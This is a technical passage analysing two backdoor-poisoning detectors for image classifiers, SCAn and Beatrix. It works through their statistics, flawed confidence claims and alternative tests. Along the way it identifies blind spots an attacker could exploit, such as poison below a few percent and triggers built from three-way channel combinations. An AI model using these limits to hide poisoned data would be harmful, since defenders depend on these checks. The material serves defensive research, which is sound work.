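score = [2 tr(A²) + (tr A)²] / [d(d + 2)]

Here d is the number of features, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is the squared relative difference between the class's variance and the pooled variance, averaged over all directions. With two features, a class that has twice the pooled variance along one axis and exactly the pooled variance along the other has A = diag(1, 0) and a score of 3/8. The square root of the score is about 0.61, so the class's variance typically differs from the pooled variance by about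 61%.

Müller and Hein averaged this score over all classes for three networks that classify ImageNet photographs. They also tried first dividing each feature vector by its length, because the average length differed greatly between classes in some networks. The typical differences in the table are the square roots of their scores.

| Network | Score | Typical difference in variance | Score after dividing by length |
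|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 51% | 0.12 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 49% | 0.15 |
| ViT-B with augmentation and regularisation | 0.05 | 22% | 0.05 |

All three networks classify the same kinds of objects, so whether classes vary alike depends on the network as well as the data. A network's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it fits the assumption that they do. The ViT fits much better than SwinV2-B, although it classifies fewer ImageNet images correctly (84.5% compared with 87.1%).

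Müller and Hein wanted to recognise inputs unlike anything in the training data, and dividing the features by their length made their detector more reliable. Their experiments did not involve poisoned classes. If a trigger mainly makes the features larger, dividing by length could remove some of the evidence, so a defender should try the test with and without this step.

The score needs enough images per class. Even if the assumption holds exactly and the features are normal, a covariance matrix estimated with n degrees of freedom gives an average score of 2/n. With 30 reference images, n is 29 and the average is 0.07, which is already more than the ViT's score. It is better to run the check on the training set itself, where a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images and the noise level is only 0.0004.

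Poison in the training set barely changes the score, because the score averages over many directions. In the example above, poison raised the variance in one direction from 1 to 15. With 512 features, that adds only about 0.002 to the class's score. The score is therefore useful only for checking whether the other classes provide a fair standard for judging the suspect one, not for finding poison.

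### Are the features normally distributed?

SCAn also assumes that the variation follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* challenges this assumption with a Shapiro–Wilk test, which compares the sorted values of a sample with the spacing expected of normal data. In its experiment on a sample-specific attack, about 60% of the features failed the test at the 95% confidence level, compared with the roughly 5% expected if all the features were normal.

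The result shows that the values are not exactly normal, but it is less informative about how much this matters. With a large enough sample, the Shapiro–Wilk test rejects normality even when the data depart only slightly from a bell curve. The published figure's caption also omits whether the sample mixed several classes or included poisoned images, either of which would produce non-normal values even if each group were normal.

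Features can also be non-normal without a backdoor. Müller and Hein found that the features of SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B, neither of which had been poisoned, had far more extreme values than a normal distribution would have. The ViT's features were close to normal. Tang and colleagues, however, consider the normal distribution a good description of features from tens of thousands of images, and cite SCAn's success as evidence.

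*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* raises two further objections about the poisoned images. SCAn assumes that poisoned images vary around their own average exactly as clean images do, and that the two averages differ. These assumptions may not hold for sample-specific triggers, because a trigger that changes from image to image can add variation of its own and may shift the average very little.

These problems affect SCAn's mixture test much more than its formula for μ, which remains the best linear estimate for any distribution with covariances S_μ and S_ε. The test's likelihoods assume normal distributions, so even a clean class with many extreme values can fit two normal populations considerably better than one.

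## Testing whether a class holds one population or two

After the defender estimates S_ε, SCAn models each class in two ways with the same S_ε, first with a single identity and then with two, μ₁ and μ₂. The two-identity model has to estimate the groups and their identities together, because the defender doesn't know which images belong to which group.

In an example with two features, a class has 1,000 images. The variance from ordinary variation is 25 along the first axis, which is wide, and 0.25 along the second, which is narrow. The 900 clean images are centred on (0, 0) and the 100 poisoned images on (0, 2), so the two centres differ only along the narrow axis.

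The poison raises the variance along the narrow axis to 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 2² = 0.61. The wide axis has a variance of 25, so it remains the top singular direction, and spectral signatures would miss the poison.

### Finding the two groups

Tang and colleagues find the groups with a loop that they run on each class separately:

1. Assign every image to group 1 or group 2 at random.
2. Estimate μ₁ from the images in group 1 and μ₂ from those in group 2, with the same formula that gives a class's identity.
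3. Compute the direction v = S_ε⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂).
4. Project every feature vector r onto v and compare the result with the threshold t = ½(μ₁ᵀS_ε⁻¹μ₁ − μ₂ᵀS_ε⁻¹μ₂). Images above t go to group 1 and the rest to group 2.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the groups stop changing.

The direction v comes from linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two labelled groups. It maximizes the ratio of the squared gap between the two projected means to the projected spread within the groups. Multiplying by S_ε⁻¹ gives more weight to gaps along axes where the spread within the groups is small, as Mahalanobis distance does.

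Suppose the random assignment in step 1 produces two means that differ by 0.3 along the wide axis and 0.05 along the narrow one. Then v = (0.3/25, 0.05/0.25) = (0.012, 0.2), which points almost entirely along the narrow axis. The poisoned images score about 0.4 higher than the clean ones, whose scores have a standard deviation of about 0.12. After one reassignment, nearly all 100 poisoned images are in the same group, along with roughly a third of the clean ones. The next pair of means is farther apart on the narrow axis, and the dividing line moves towards the poisoned images.

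Step 4 is equivalent to assigning each image to the mean with the smaller Mahalanobis distance, so the loop is close to ordinary 2-means clustering on rescaled features. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) describes the usual version, Lloyd's algorithm, which also alternates between computing centres and reassigning points. Lloyd's algorithm always converges, but possibly to a local optimum. SCAn's loop can do the same, so it is sensible to run it from several random starts for every class and keep the best result.

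Tang and colleagues' formula for step 4 has its inequality the wrong way round. In the example, with the clean images as group 1, v is (0, −8) and t is −8. A clean image at 0.2 on the narrow axis projects to −1.6, which is above t, so it belongs in group 1, but the printed rule puts it in group 2. Code that follows the printed rule swaps the two labels in every round. The groups can still be right, but a check for unchanged labels never succeeds. If the code then compares each image with the wrong mean, the final statistic is about −14,560 instead of 1,440.

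### The statistic J

SCAn's statistic J is twice the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods. Because both descriptions use the same S_ε, most terms cancel and leave

J = Σ [(r − μ_t)ᵀS_ε⁻¹(r − μ_t) − (r − μ_j)ᵀS_ε⁻¹(r − μ_j)]

The sum runs over all images in the class, where μ_t is the identity of the whole class and μ_j is the identity of the group that contains the image. Each term is the image's squared Mahalanobis distance from μ_t minus its squared Mahalanobis distance from μ_j.

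In the example, the squared distances from the class mean add up to about 3,440. The squared distances from the correct group means add up to about 2,000, so J is about 1,440. On average, a clean image contributes 0.16 to J and a poisoned one contributes 12.96, so the poisoned images account for 90% of J even though they make up only 10% of the class.

An appendix to *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* derives a short formula for J. Let the class contain n₁ clean and n₂ poisoned images, N in total, and assume that the loop has assigned all of them correctly. The class mean is the weighted average

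μ_t = (n₁/N)μ₁ + (n₂/N)μ₂

A clean image has features μ₁ + e, where e is its ordinary variation. It therefore differs from the class mean by (n₂/N)(μ₁ − μ₂) + e, and from its own group's mean by e alone. Write D for the Mahalanobis distance between the two group means, so that D² = (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀS_ε⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂). Subtracting the two squared distances leaves (n₂/N)²D² plus a term proportional to e, which averages zero over the images. In the same way, each poisoned image contributes (n₁/N)²D². Adding up gives

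J ≈ n₁(n₂/N)²D² + n₂(n₁/N)²D² = (n₁n₂/N)D²

In the example, D² is 2²/0.25 = 16 and n₁n₂/N is 900 × 100/1,000 = 90, so their product is again 1,440. If μ₁, μ₂ and μ_t are the averages of their images, the terms in e cancel and the formula is exact for any division into two groups, even an incorrect one.

Like SCAn, ordinary 2-means clustering splits the class in the way that most reduces squared distances, but it measures them in the original units, without SCAn's rescaling. Separating the poison would reduce them by 0.09 × 4 = 0.36 per image, while halving the class along the wide axis would reduce them by about 15.9, so 2-means cuts along the wide axis.

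Chakravarti, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2019), in *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit*, proved that when data contains two groups of equal size and some other direction has sufficiently more variance than the one that separates them, 2-means divides the data along the higher-variance direction. A significance test based on this division can then keep missing the groups, no matter how much data there is.

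### Comparing classes

A J of 1,440 means little until the defender knows what clean classes produce. Tang and colleagues first standardise J with a number k, the degrees of freedom:

J̄ = (J − k)/√(2k)

The test then computes each class's anomaly index J* from the median and median absolute deviation of J̄ over all classes, and reports a class as contaminated if its J* exceeds e², or about 7.39.

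If k is the same for every class, it has no effect on the result. Subtracting k shifts every class and the median equally, and dividing by √(2k) shrinks the deviations and the MAD by the same factor. That leaves

J* = |J − median(J)| / (1.4826 × MAD(J))

Suppose the median J in the example is 637, the typical value for a clean class of this size (derived in the next part of the calculation). The class with 10% poison lies 803 above the median, so SCAn flags it only if the scaled MAD is below about 109. If J varies more than that among the clean classes, SCAn misses the poisoned class.

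J also grows in proportion to the number of images in the class. A clean class of about 2,260 images typically has a J of 1,440, the same as the poisoned class of 1,000. Small classes can also cause false alarms, because the formula uses the absolute difference from the median. If most classes had a J near 637 with a scaled MAD of 30, a clean class of 100 images would have a J of about 64 and an index of 19.

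When class sizes differ a lot, comparing J/N would remove most of this effect, although J/N varies more by chance in small classes. It is also worth checking that a flagged class lies above the median.

### How rare the poison can be

A clean class does not have a J of zero, because the loop always finds two groups. If the features are normal, the best it can do is to cut the class through its mean. Each half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 has its average √(2/π), or about 0.80, from the centre. The two halves are thus 1.60 apart, D² is 8/π, and n₁n₂/N is N/4, so

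J ≈ (N/4)(8/π) = N × 2/π

For 1,000 images this is 637. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, proved more generally that, for any number of features, the best division of a normal population into two groups removes 2/π of the variance along its widest direction and none along the others. After rescaling by the correct S_ε, every direction has variance 1.

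Separating the poison gives N × p(1 − p)D², where p is the poisoned share. This has to exceed N × 2/π, or else the loop can do better by ignoring the poison and cutting the clean images in half. At the example's distance of 4, the two are equal when p is 4.2%. Class size does not matter, since both sides grow with N. The limit depends heavily on the distance between the groups:

| Mahalanobis distance D | Share below which halving the class beats separating the poison |
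|---|---|
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 7.7% |
| 4 | 4.2% |
| 6 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.6% |

Below a distance of about 1.6, separating the poison never wins.

This calculation assumes that the loop either separates the groups correctly or ignores the poison, but the loop can put the dividing line anywhere. The next table gives the highest J from any cut across the narrow axis in the example, for different amounts of poison in a class of 1,000.

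| Poisoned images | J with the correct groups | Highest J from any cut | Group containing the poison under that cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 637 | – |
| 20 | 314 | 749 | about 440 images |
| 40 | 614 | 885 | about 350 images |
| 70 | 1,042 | 1,160 | about 190 images |
| 100 | 1,440 | 1,527 | about 140 images |

As the poison becomes rarer, the line moves into the clean images. With 40 poisoned images, the group that contains them is almost 90% clean, so it is no use as a list of images to delete. The class's J is still 39% higher than a clean class's, so the class could stand out even though the loop no longer isolates the poison.

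Whether a poisoned class stands out depends on how much J varies among clean classes. Chakravarti and colleagues quote a result of Hartigan's which implies that chance alone gives J a standard deviation of about 0.96√N, or 30 for a class of 1,000 images. If clean classes differed only by chance, SCAn's threshold would be about 861, and 40 poisoned images, which give a J of 885, would be just enough to exceed it. But real classes also differ in how much they vary, and a clean class with 39% more variance than usual in one direction would also have a J of 885.

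Both tables assume two features. With many features and few images, the data always look spread out along some direction by chance. Huang and colleagues cite a formula for the largest variance in pure noise of variance 1, which is (1 + √(d/N))² for d features and N images. With 512 features and 1,000 images, it equals 2.94. Splitting a clean class in two along that direction gives a J of about 1,870, well above the 1,440 from separating the poison.

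The shrinkage in SCAn's formula for μ partly protects SCAn. On GTSRB, μ₁ and μ₂ can differ in at most 42 directions. This lowers the figure expected by chance to about 920, but J then doesn't measure any part of the poison's shift outside those directions.

The distance between the two groups varies with the trigger. Tang and colleagues found that small triggers in the centre of the image mixed the groups most, though SCAn still detected the hardest of these triggers.

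### One wide population or two narrow ones

A high J alone does not show that a class contains two populations. In the example, the poison raises the variance along the narrow axis from 0.25 to 0.61, a factor of 2.44. A clean class with the same variance but only one population would have a J of 1,000 × 2.44 × 2/π, or about 1,553, slightly more than the poisoned class's 1,527.

SCAn cannot distinguish a class that contains two populations from a class that contains one unusually wide population, because it fixes the spread at S_ε whether it fits one mean or two. When a single population is wider than S_ε, neither model fits well, but two means fit better than one. J is therefore largely a measure of excess variance, and the test depends heavily on the assumption that all clean classes vary alike.

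Comparing the class with a single population that has the class's own covariance would not reveal the poisoning in the example. SigClust, a clustering test used in cancer genetics, makes this kind of comparison. It measures how much 2-means reduces the squared distances in the real data, then repeats the measurement on data simulated from one normal population with the estimated variances. Even after rescaling by S_ε, the simulated classes would have a typical J of 1,553, so the poisoned class's J of 1,527 would not stand out.

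The weakness comes from 2-means itself, which tends to produce groups of similar size. Keefe and Marron (2023), in *Powerful significance testing for unbalanced clusters*, show this with an elongated cloud of 60 points and two distant outliers. Treating the outliers as their own group leaves 67% of the total squared distance within the groups, while cutting the cloud in half leaves 43%, so 2-means cuts the cloud. Poison is usually a small minority, so this tendency makes it harder to detect.

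Keefe and Marron divide each group's squared distances by a power of the group's size, which gives small groups more influence. They recommend trying powers of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 and keeping the most significant result. They advise against a power of 1, which tends to separate one or two outliers regardless of the data. With this weighting, they found strong support for a group of three tumours among 551. The method is therefore promising for detecting rare poison, although this result came from gene measurements rather than network features.

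A smaller change to SCAn would also help. Its likelihood leaves out how common each group is. In a full mixture model, an image from a group that makes up a tenth of the class has its likelihood multiplied by 0.1, and an image from the other group by 0.9. Including these factors subtracts 2N[−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] from J, where p is now the share of images in the smaller group. The penalty is greatest for equal halves:

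| Division of a class of 1,000 | J | Penalty | J after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean class, cut in half | 637 | 1,386 | −750 |
| Wide clean class (2.44 times the variance), cut in half | 1,553 | 1,386 | 167 |
| 10% poison, correct groups | 1,440 | 650 | 790 |
| 4% poison, correct groups | 614 | 336 | 278 |
| 1% poison, correct groups | 158 | 112 | 46 |

With the penalty, splitting an ordinary clean class in half no longer looks like an improvement, but separating out even 1% poison does. A less even split could raise the wide clean class to about 195, which is still far below the class with 10% poison. In this example, then, the 4% limit comes largely from the missing factors, not from a lack of information in the data. The table again assumes two features and correct groups, and a real loop might not find ten poisoned images among a thousand.

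### Why the chi-squared argument fails

Tang and colleagues justify their standardisation with Wilks' theorem. Suppose one description of the data is a special case of another. If the simpler description is true and there is enough data, twice the log-likelihood ratio follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of extra parameters in the larger description. A chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom has mean k and variance 2k, and is close to normal for large k. The formula for J̄ follows from these properties. They put k as high as tens of thousands, and conclude that an index above e² rules out a single population with a confidence of more than 1 − 10⁻⁹.

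Brazzale and Mameli (2022) list the theorem's conditions in *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings*. Different parameter values must give different distributions, the number of parameters must stay fixed as the data grow, and the true values must not lie on the edge of the permitted range. Mixtures break these conditions. If a class has only one population, the second group's share can be zero, which is on the edge, and its mean can then take any value. Or the two means can be equal, and the share can then take any value. *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models* (2025) states that the conditions fail in every finite mixture model.

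Statisticians noticed the problem by 1971 and spent decades looking for the right distribution. Shi and Drton (2024) recount this history in *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models*. An early proposal was to double the degrees of freedom, but later simulations supported it only in some settings. In 1985 Hartigan studied a simple case, a standard normal population with a possible second group of unknown mean and share. He conjectured that the likelihood ratio grows without limit, at the rate log log n for n observations, instead of converging to a fixed distribution. Liu and Shao completed the proof in 2004.

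That growth is slow, since log log n rises only from 1.9 to 2.6 between a thousand observations and a million. Over the same range, SCAn's J for a clean class rises from 637 to 637,000. J grows faster because SCAn assigns every image to whichever mean fits it better, while a true mixture likelihood averages over both assignments.

Each assignment is in effect an extra parameter, so the number of parameters grows with the number of images in the class. Brazzale and Mameli give a classic example of how this can bias an estimate. Suppose a dataset consists of pairs of measurements, where each pair has its own unknown mean but all pairs share one variance. As the number of pairs grows, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance approaches half the true value, because each mean is estimated from only two measurements. Similarly, SCAn estimates each assignment from a single image.

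No choice of k fixes the formula. In the two-feature example, the second mean adds two parameters, so J should be around 2 for a clean class, but it is 637. Also counting the 1,000 labels makes k equal to 1,002, which gives a clean class a J̄ of −8.

Shi and Drton note that the likelihood has no maximum when each group has its own variance, because one group can shrink onto a single data point, where its density becomes infinite. SCAn avoids this problem by fixing both groups' covariance at S_ε.

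Chen and Witten identify a related error, which is to cluster the data and then test whether the clusters' means differ as if the clusters had been chosen in advance. They simulated 2,000 datasets of 100 points, each dataset drawn from a single population, and the usual test found differences far too often. Clustering half the data and testing on the other half did not help, because the analyst still had to use the held-out points' values to assign them to clusters.

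SCAn can still be useful, since k cancels and it decides by comparing classes. But the stated confidence has no basis. For normal data, an index above 7.39 would have a probability of about 10⁻¹³, even smaller than claimed. For other distributions, the probability can be much larger. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, allows up to 1.8% of values to lie at least that many standard deviations from the mean, or nearly one of GTSRB's 43 classes. The threshold of e² is best treated as a rule of thumb that worked on the datasets Tang and colleagues tried.

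### Tests with a known error rate

The simplest way for a defender to get a significance level for one class is a parametric bootstrap, which Brazzale and Mameli recommend for mixtures where the theoretical distribution is no help. The defender draws artificial feature vectors from a single normal population with covariance S_ε, one for each image in the class, then runs SCAn's loop on them and records J. After 1,000 repetitions, the share of artificial classes with a J at least as high as the real class's J estimates the chance of a false alarm. This method accounts for the size of the class, the number of features and the loop's freedom to choose its groups, but it still flags a naturally wide class as poisoned.

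Chen and Witten instead correct for the clustering directly. They compute the probability of a difference this large between the two means, considering only datasets that 2-means would split into the same groups. Their method assumes that the features are independent and share a known variance. Rescaling by S_ε satisfies this assumption if S_ε is accurate.

Shi and Drton study the split likelihood ratio test, which needs almost no conditions. The defender fits a two-group mixture to half of the images, then computes the likelihood of the other half under this mixture and under the best single normal population. The test rejects the single population at level α if twice the log of the ratio of the mixture's likelihood to the single population's exceeds −2 ln α, which is 9.2 for a 1% error rate. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 43 classes at 1%, the threshold rises to 16.7. Unlike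 the procedure that Chen and Witten criticise, this test never assigns the held-out images to groups. For Hartigan's simple case, Shi and Drton proved that it can detect differences as small as the ordinary likelihood ratio test can, up to a constant factor.

In the two-feature example, a perfectly fitted mixture would have a log-likelihood about 0.155 higher per image than a single population with the same overall variance. Over 500 held-out images, twice the total gain is 155, far above either threshold, so this test can separate the poisoned class from the wide clean one, which J cannot do. The test is harder to apply to real features. In a layer with 512 features, a class of 1,000 images has too little data to fit a full covariance matrix for each group, so the defender would first have to reduce the dimensions or restrict the covariance.

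Chakravarti and colleagues' own test, RIFT, also splits the data, but it checks only whether the mixture fits the held-out data significantly better, without assuming that either description is true. They also offer a version based on the median log-ratio, which a few extreme images cannot distort.

Even a test with a guaranteed error rate can reject a clean class, for example one that mixes day and night photographs of a traffic sign. A small p-value shows only that the class is not a single normal population, so the defender still has to compare the class with the others. This comparison works only if there are enough classes and most are clean.

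## Describing an input by which channels fire together

SCAn compares average features, so it can miss sample-specific triggers, which may barely shift those averages. Beatrix instead measures which channels are active at the same places in the image.

A layer with n channels produces n maps of m positions each, which form a table v with n rows and m columns. The Gram matrix is

G = vvᵀ

The entry for two channels is the product of their values at each position, summed over all positions. It is large if both channels are strongly active in the same places. *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) describes it as how often two features appear together, although it also depends on how strongly they appear. Each diagonal entry is the sum of one channel's squared values.

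Suppose a layer has two channels with four positions each. For one image, both maps are (2, 0, 2, 0). For another, one map is (2, 0, 2, 0) and the other is (0, 2, 0, 2). Every map averages 1, so a network that averages its maps passes on the same two numbers for both images. The diagonal entries are also all 8. But the off-diagonal entry is 8 for the first image and 0 for the second, because the second image's channels never fire at the same position.

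The matrix does not depend on where in the image the channels fire, because shuffling the positions in the same way in every map leaves all the sums unchanged. *Deep Painterly Harmonization* (2018) describes this as an advantage for image editing, and it also helps a defender if the trigger's position varies. However, G does not record when an ordinary pattern appears in an unusual place, while SCR's flattened maps preserve that information.

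### Higher orders

The Gram matrix of order p raises every activation to the power p before the multiplication and takes the p-th root of every entry afterwards:

Gᵖ = (vᵖ(vᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p)

A channel's map might be (1, 1, 1, 1) in one image and (2, 0, 0, 0) in another. At order 1, the diagonal entry is 4 for both. At order 2, the maps become (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 0), their sums of squares are 4 and 16, and the entries are the square roots of those sums, 2 and 4. As the order p grows, the first entry falls towards 1 and the second stays at 4. A high-order entry approaches the largest product at any single position, so a few strong activations affect it much more than many weak ones. This should help detect a small trigger that excites channels strongly in one spot.

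The root keeps all orders on the same scale. If every activation doubles, every entry becomes four times as large at every order. Without the root, each entry would become about a million times as large at order 10. If the chosen layer has negative values, an odd order can give a negative sum, so software has to take the root of the sum's absolute value and then restore the sign. Layers that end in a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, avoid this problem.

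The defender also has to read the maps before the network averages them. If each channel has only one non-negative number, the entry for channels i and j is xᵢxⱼ at every order, so the higher orders repeat the first and the matrix adds no information beyond the feature vector.

### From style transfer to poisoned images

Gram matrices came into this field from work on imitating artistic style. *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015) describes how to repaint a photograph in the style of a painting by adjusting an image until its Gram matrices at several layers match the painting's. Textures and brush strokes depend much more on which features occur together than on where they occur.

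*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) used Gram matrices to recognise inputs that belong to none of a network's classes. If a network classifies an image as a dog, but its channels do not fire together as they did for the dogs in the training data, the image is probably not a dog. The paper introduced higher-order Gram matrices because some of these inputs had many tiny activations that added up to ordinary-looking entries.

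Their detector worked very well on images unlike the training data. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that accepted 95% of normal test images, it rejected 97.6% of photographs of house numbers but only 32.9% of images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other kinds of objects. A simple check of the network's confidence did about as well on CIFAR-100 (33.3%). *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark, shows the same pattern. The Gram detector ranked a random outlier above a random normal image 95.5% of the time on average, compared with 93.1% for ViM and 89.5% for ATS, two alternatives. It did so almost 100% of the time for the most extreme outliers and 88.1% of the time for those closest to the training data.

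It is not obvious which kind of outlier a poisoned image resembles. A stop sign with a sticker comes from the same dataset as the speed limit signs it is mixed in with, which makes it a near outlier. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* argues that poisoned images can still be treated as outliers because their intermediate features do not match the label the network gives them. The trigger also adds activity. Subtle triggers presumably add less, so they should be harder to detect.

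Beatrix changes most details of Sastry and Oore's method to suit a defender who has little clean data and cannot fully trust it.

| | Sastry and Oore | Beatrix |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | All | One intermediate layer |
| Orders | 1 to 10 | 1 to 9 at first, then 1 to 4 |
| References for a class | All training images that the network assigns to it | 30 clean images |
| Normal range of an entry | Smallest to largest value | Median ± 10 MADs |
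| Image score | Sum over layers, each divided by its average on clean images | Average over all entries |

The change of range matters most. Suppose an entry lies between 6 and 10 in 27 clean references but equals 30 in three poisoned images included by mistake. The range from smallest to largest then extends to 30, so the poisoned images fall within it. The median is still about 8 and the MAD about 1, so Beatrix's range ends near 18 and excludes them. In a direct comparison with contaminated references, Beatrix was much more robust than the older detector.

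The older range would also be too narrow with 30 reference images, even if all of them were clean. By symmetry, a new clean image has a 2 in 31 chance of having the smallest or largest value yet for any given entry. In a layer with 512 channels, about 8,500 entries per order would therefore fall outside the range on average. With 5,000 training images per class, the average would be about 50.

### The argument from moments

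The Gram matrix combines two familiar quantities. Divide it by the number of positions m, and for any image

G/m = μμᵀ + S

where μ contains the average of each channel over the image and S is the covariance of the channels across positions. In the first example, both images have channel averages of 1, which contribute 1 × 1 = 1 to the off-diagonal entry. The covariance is 1 when the maps coincide and −1 when they alternate. The totals are 2 and 0, or 8 and 0 after multiplying by the four positions.

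*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* applies the same identity to whole populations. Let the clean features have mean u₁ and covariance S₁, and the poisoned features u₂ and S₂. Their expected Gram matrices differ by

u₁u₁ᵀ − u₂u₂ᵀ + S₁ − S₂

If the two means are equal, the first two terms cancel and S₁ − S₂ remains, so the two populations can still have different Gram matrices. Higher orders repeat the comparison with powers of the features, so they can also detect differences in shape. The identity holds only before taking the p-th root, because taking the root before averaging generally gives a different result from taking it afterward.

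This is a good reason to try Gram matrices, but it doesn't guarantee that they separate clean from poisoned images. For example, a change in the mean can offset a change in the covariance. Risser, Wilmot and Barnes (2017), in *Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses*, noticed this because textures generated from Gram matrices had unstable brightness and contrast. A map with the value 0.707 everywhere and a map that is half 0 and half 1 both have a mean square of 1/2, so their Gram matrices are equal. Risser and colleagues also searched for features with the same Gram matrix but different variances, using up to 64 channels, and found a solution in every case. Order 2 separates the two maps in their simple example, since the mean fourth powers are 1/4 and 1/2.

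Other differences are invisible at every order. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, proved that matching two images' Gram matrices is equivalent to minimising the maximum mean discrepancy between their features, a distance between distributions, with a second-order polynomial kernel. *Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) points out that such a comparison cannot detect a reversal of all signs, or relationships in which one channel depends on two or more others. For example, take three channels with these maps:

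| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Channel 2 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Channel 3 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

In both images, each channel fires at two positions and each pair of channels fires together at one. Since all values are 0 or 1, raising them to a power does not change them, so the two images have identical Gram matrices at every order. But all three channels fire together at the last position of image B and at no position in image A. A trigger that the network recognises by such a three-way combination could escape detection, unless it also changes how often pairs of channels fire together.

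The argument also concerns averages over a population, while Beatrix classifies one image at a time. Suppose an entry is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4, and its mean is 8 in clean images and 10 in poisoned ones. A threshold of about 14.6 accepts 95% of the clean images but flags only 13% of the poisoned ones. Combining thousands of entries can improve on this, but only to the extent that they provide independent evidence.

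Finally, the defender does not know the true distribution of any entry. With 30 references and bell-shaped values, the estimated MAD is typically off by about a fifth, and among hundreds of thousands of entries some estimates will be much worse.

The better evidence comes from an experiment in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, which plots the target class of a CIFAR-10 network with a sample-specific backdoor along the two directions of greatest variation. Clean and poisoned images overlap heavily in the ordinary features but separate in the Gram features. Covariance and higher orders therefore carry information about at least this attack.

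### How Beatrix scores an image

Beatrix scores each image in these steps:

1. Run the class's clean references through the network and compute their Gram matrices for orders 1 to P.
2. Keep the entries on and above the diagonal, since the matrix is symmetric, and join all orders into one long list.
3. For each entry in the list, compute the median and MAD over the references.
4. Set the entry's normal range to the median ± 10 MADs.
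5. Compute the same list for the image under test, and use the ranges of the class that the network predicts. An entry inside its range scores 0. An entry outside scores its distance from the nearer end of the range, divided by the value at that end.
6. Add up these relative excesses and divide by the number of entries.
7. Flag the image if its score exceeds a threshold set from clean images.

If an entry has a median of 8 and an MAD of 0.5, its range is 3 to 13. A value of 26 scores (26 − 13)/13 = 1, and a value of 1.5 scores (3 − 1.5)/3 = 0.5.

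A layer with n channels has n(n + 1)/2 entries per order. A layer with 512 channels therefore has 512 × 513/2 = 131,328 entries per order, or 525,312 across four orders. If 1% of these entries score 1 and the rest score 0, the image's score is 0.01.

To set the threshold, the defender holds out a share of the clean images, estimates the ranges from the rest, and scores the held-out images. Repeating this with different random draws gives a distribution of clean scores, and the defender can use its 95th percentile, for example, as the threshold. Holding images out is essential because they would otherwise be scored against ranges they helped to set. If the software sets a separate threshold for each class, 30 reference images per class give only a rough estimate, because only one or two of them score above the 95th percentile.

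For bell-shaped data, ten MADs is 6.7 standard deviations on each side, so an entry contributes only if it is far outside the normal range. This width also makes the test largely one-sided. After a ReLU, no entry can be negative, so an entry can fall below the range only if the MAD is less than a tenth of the median. In the first example, a drop from 8 to 0 would count only if the MAD were below 0.8. Beatrix therefore mostly detects channels that fire together unusually strongly, and often misses channels that fail to fire together when they should.

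If two channels never fire together in most of the references, the median and MAD are both zero, and any activity in that entry leads to division by zero. Adding a small constant avoids the error but can let a single entry dominate the score. If the layer has negative values, the lower end of a range can also be negative, and the published formula then subtracts from the score instead of adding to it. Sastry and Oore avoid this by dividing by the absolute value of the lower end.

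BackdoorBench's *detection_pretrain.beatrix* follows the same steps of extracting features, computing Gram matrices and deviations, and applying a threshold. It reports the true and false positive rates for individual images. Deciding whether a whole class is poisoned requires a further step in Beatrix, a kernel test that compares the flagged images with the rest.

In an independent test, Yang and colleagues found that the image scores caught on average 81% of the poison on CIFAR-10, but only 37% on CIFAR-100 and 54% on Tiny ImageNet.

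### Which choices matter

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* varied the highest order P from 1 to 9 and measured the false positive rate at fixed true positive rates of 95% and 99.5%. The false positive rate levelled off at P = 4, so the later experiments use four orders, which also saves time.

The paper contrasts this with Sastry and Oore's ten orders, which it says are needed especially when the outliers resemble the normal data. Sastry and Oore's results suggest the opposite. Higher orders helped in 24 of their 28 comparisons, but lowered detection rates when networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested with the similar images of CIFAR-100. They chose 10 as the limit because larger powers required extra computation to avoid numerical overflow, and the gains had already levelled off. Adding orders may therefore make it harder to detect poison that closely resembles its target class.

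Replacing the median and MAD with the mean and variance made the image scores less reliable. On CIFAR-10 with sample-specific triggers, the share of flagged images that were poisoned fell from 95.4% to 79.0%. Since half of the test images were poisoned, this means the FPR rose from about 5% to about 25%. Sastry and Oore also got worse results with means and variances, and noted that the entries are not strictly normally distributed.

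The pairs of channels may matter less than the method's rationale suggests. Sastry and Oore ran their detector with only the diagonal entries, which describe single channels, and with only the off-diagonal entries, which describe pairs. Averaged over the dissimilar datasets, the detector rejected 95.4% of outliers with the diagonal entries, 95.6% with the off-diagonal entries and 95.7% with both. The pairs helped more when Sastry and Oore used means and variances (86.6% with the diagonal entries and 90.1% with the off-diagonal ones). *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* does not repeat this comparison for poisoned images. A defender would need little computation to run it, since the diagonal has only 512 entries per order.

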